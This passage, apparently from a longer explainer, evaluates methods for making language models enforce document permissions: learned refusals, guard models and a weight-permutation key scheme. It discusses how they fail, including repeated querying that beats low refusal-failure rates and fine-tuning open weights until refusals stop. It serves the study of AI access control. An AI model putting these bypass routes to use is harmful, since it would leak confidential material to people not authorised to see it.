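The measured rates support the objection. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds independently, someone has a better than even chance of getting one after eight attempts at ARBITER's 9% rate, or about 500 attempts at 0.14%, a typical rate for Chain-of-Authorization. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may reliably withhold one fact and almost never withhold another. But an employee can also learn from each refusal, which most of these tests did not measure because they used a fixed list of questions.

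A small test cannot show that a failure rate is zero. Chain-of-Authorization's rates come from 732 questions, so a rate of 0.14% means one wrong answer. If the true rate were one in 250, about one in twenty tests of that size would record no failures.

Several of the researchers claim less than the objection implies. Saha and colleagues call their method an additional layer, and Sun and colleagues describe theirs in much the same way. Li and colleagues go further and present authorization inside the model as the foundation for secure AI systems, but their results for Qwen3-1.7B are hard to reconcile with that claim.

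A second layer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose an indexer wrongly labels the memo's chunks as open to all staff. A model that reads the same labels, as in Chain-of-Authorization, will approve Dana's request for the same reason the filter did. A guard like ARBITER works from a description of her job, so it might detect that a sales manager is receiving a plan to cut forty jobs. It is therefore one of the few methods that could catch oversharing, where the access list itself is wrong. Nobody has tested it for that, and the company would have to accept the guard's wrong refusals.

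Learned refusals also suit rules about subjects rather than documents. SudoLM and sudoLLM mostly tested whether a model gives medical or legal answers to people without the right training. The information is public, so an occasional failure to refuse reveals only what the person could look up. Parental controls, which Saha and colleagues suggest, are another such case.

The evaluations have gaps that affect both sides of the argument. Every test used invented permissions, and none changed a document's permissions after training. The models were small open ones or OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, as the difference between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o suggests. The tests mostly used direct questions, so they would miss a model that hints at the closure while helping with an ordinary task. Klisura and colleagues warn that their findings may not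 carry over to open-ended writing.

### A reader who holds the weights

So far Dana has reached the model through the company's software. If the company publishes the weights, or installs them on a subsidiary's computers, she can run the model herself without the steering software or the question rewriter. She can also train the model further until it stops refusing. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work on models locked with a password, a small number of example answers was enough to recover the locked abilities.

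Their own method puts the secret in the arrangement of the weights. A key specifies how to swap certain parts of the model, about 5% of its weights, between layers. The model runs as published without the key, and applying the key reorders its weights to form a second model that can provide more information.

Rearranging a finished model would destroy it, so the researchers have to train both versions together from the start. In the first stage, both learn from public text, but only the keyed version can change the movable 5%. The public version therefore learns to rely on the rest. In the second stage, the keyed version learns the private material by changing only the movable weights:

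L = L_private + β × (drift of the public version from its earlier behaviour)

The penalty β discourages changes that would affect what the public version says.

The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights, far smaller than the models companies use as assistants. The keyed version of the smaller model recalled all 400 invented facts about people that it was taught, while the public version recalled none. The method needed about 5% more training, and the smaller model's key took up under 6 kilobytes.

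The researchers then tried three ways to recover the private facts from the published weights. Training the public version on half of the facts did not reveal any of the other half, even after 100 passes, and the trained model did no better on them than a model that had never seen them. Applying a partial key recovered almost none of the facts until more than 90% of the key was correct. Searching for unusual weights partly identified which weights the key moves, but not how to rearrange them.

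This is better evidence than exists for any trained refusal, since the attacker had the whole model and still recovered nothing. But it covers only three attacks, and El Feghali and colleagues don't prove that a stronger one would fail. The separation also falls slightly short of the strict requirement, because the public version still uses the movable weights and the penalty limits its drift but doesn't eliminate it.

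The method fits company permissions awkwardly. The researchers extended it to three levels, each including everything below it, but the finance director and Dana may each read documents that the other may not. A company would also have to train its own model from scratch, because existing models cannot be converted. The company could not revoke access either. If the finance director leaves with a copy of the weights and the key, she can keep using that model even if the company trains a new one with a new key.
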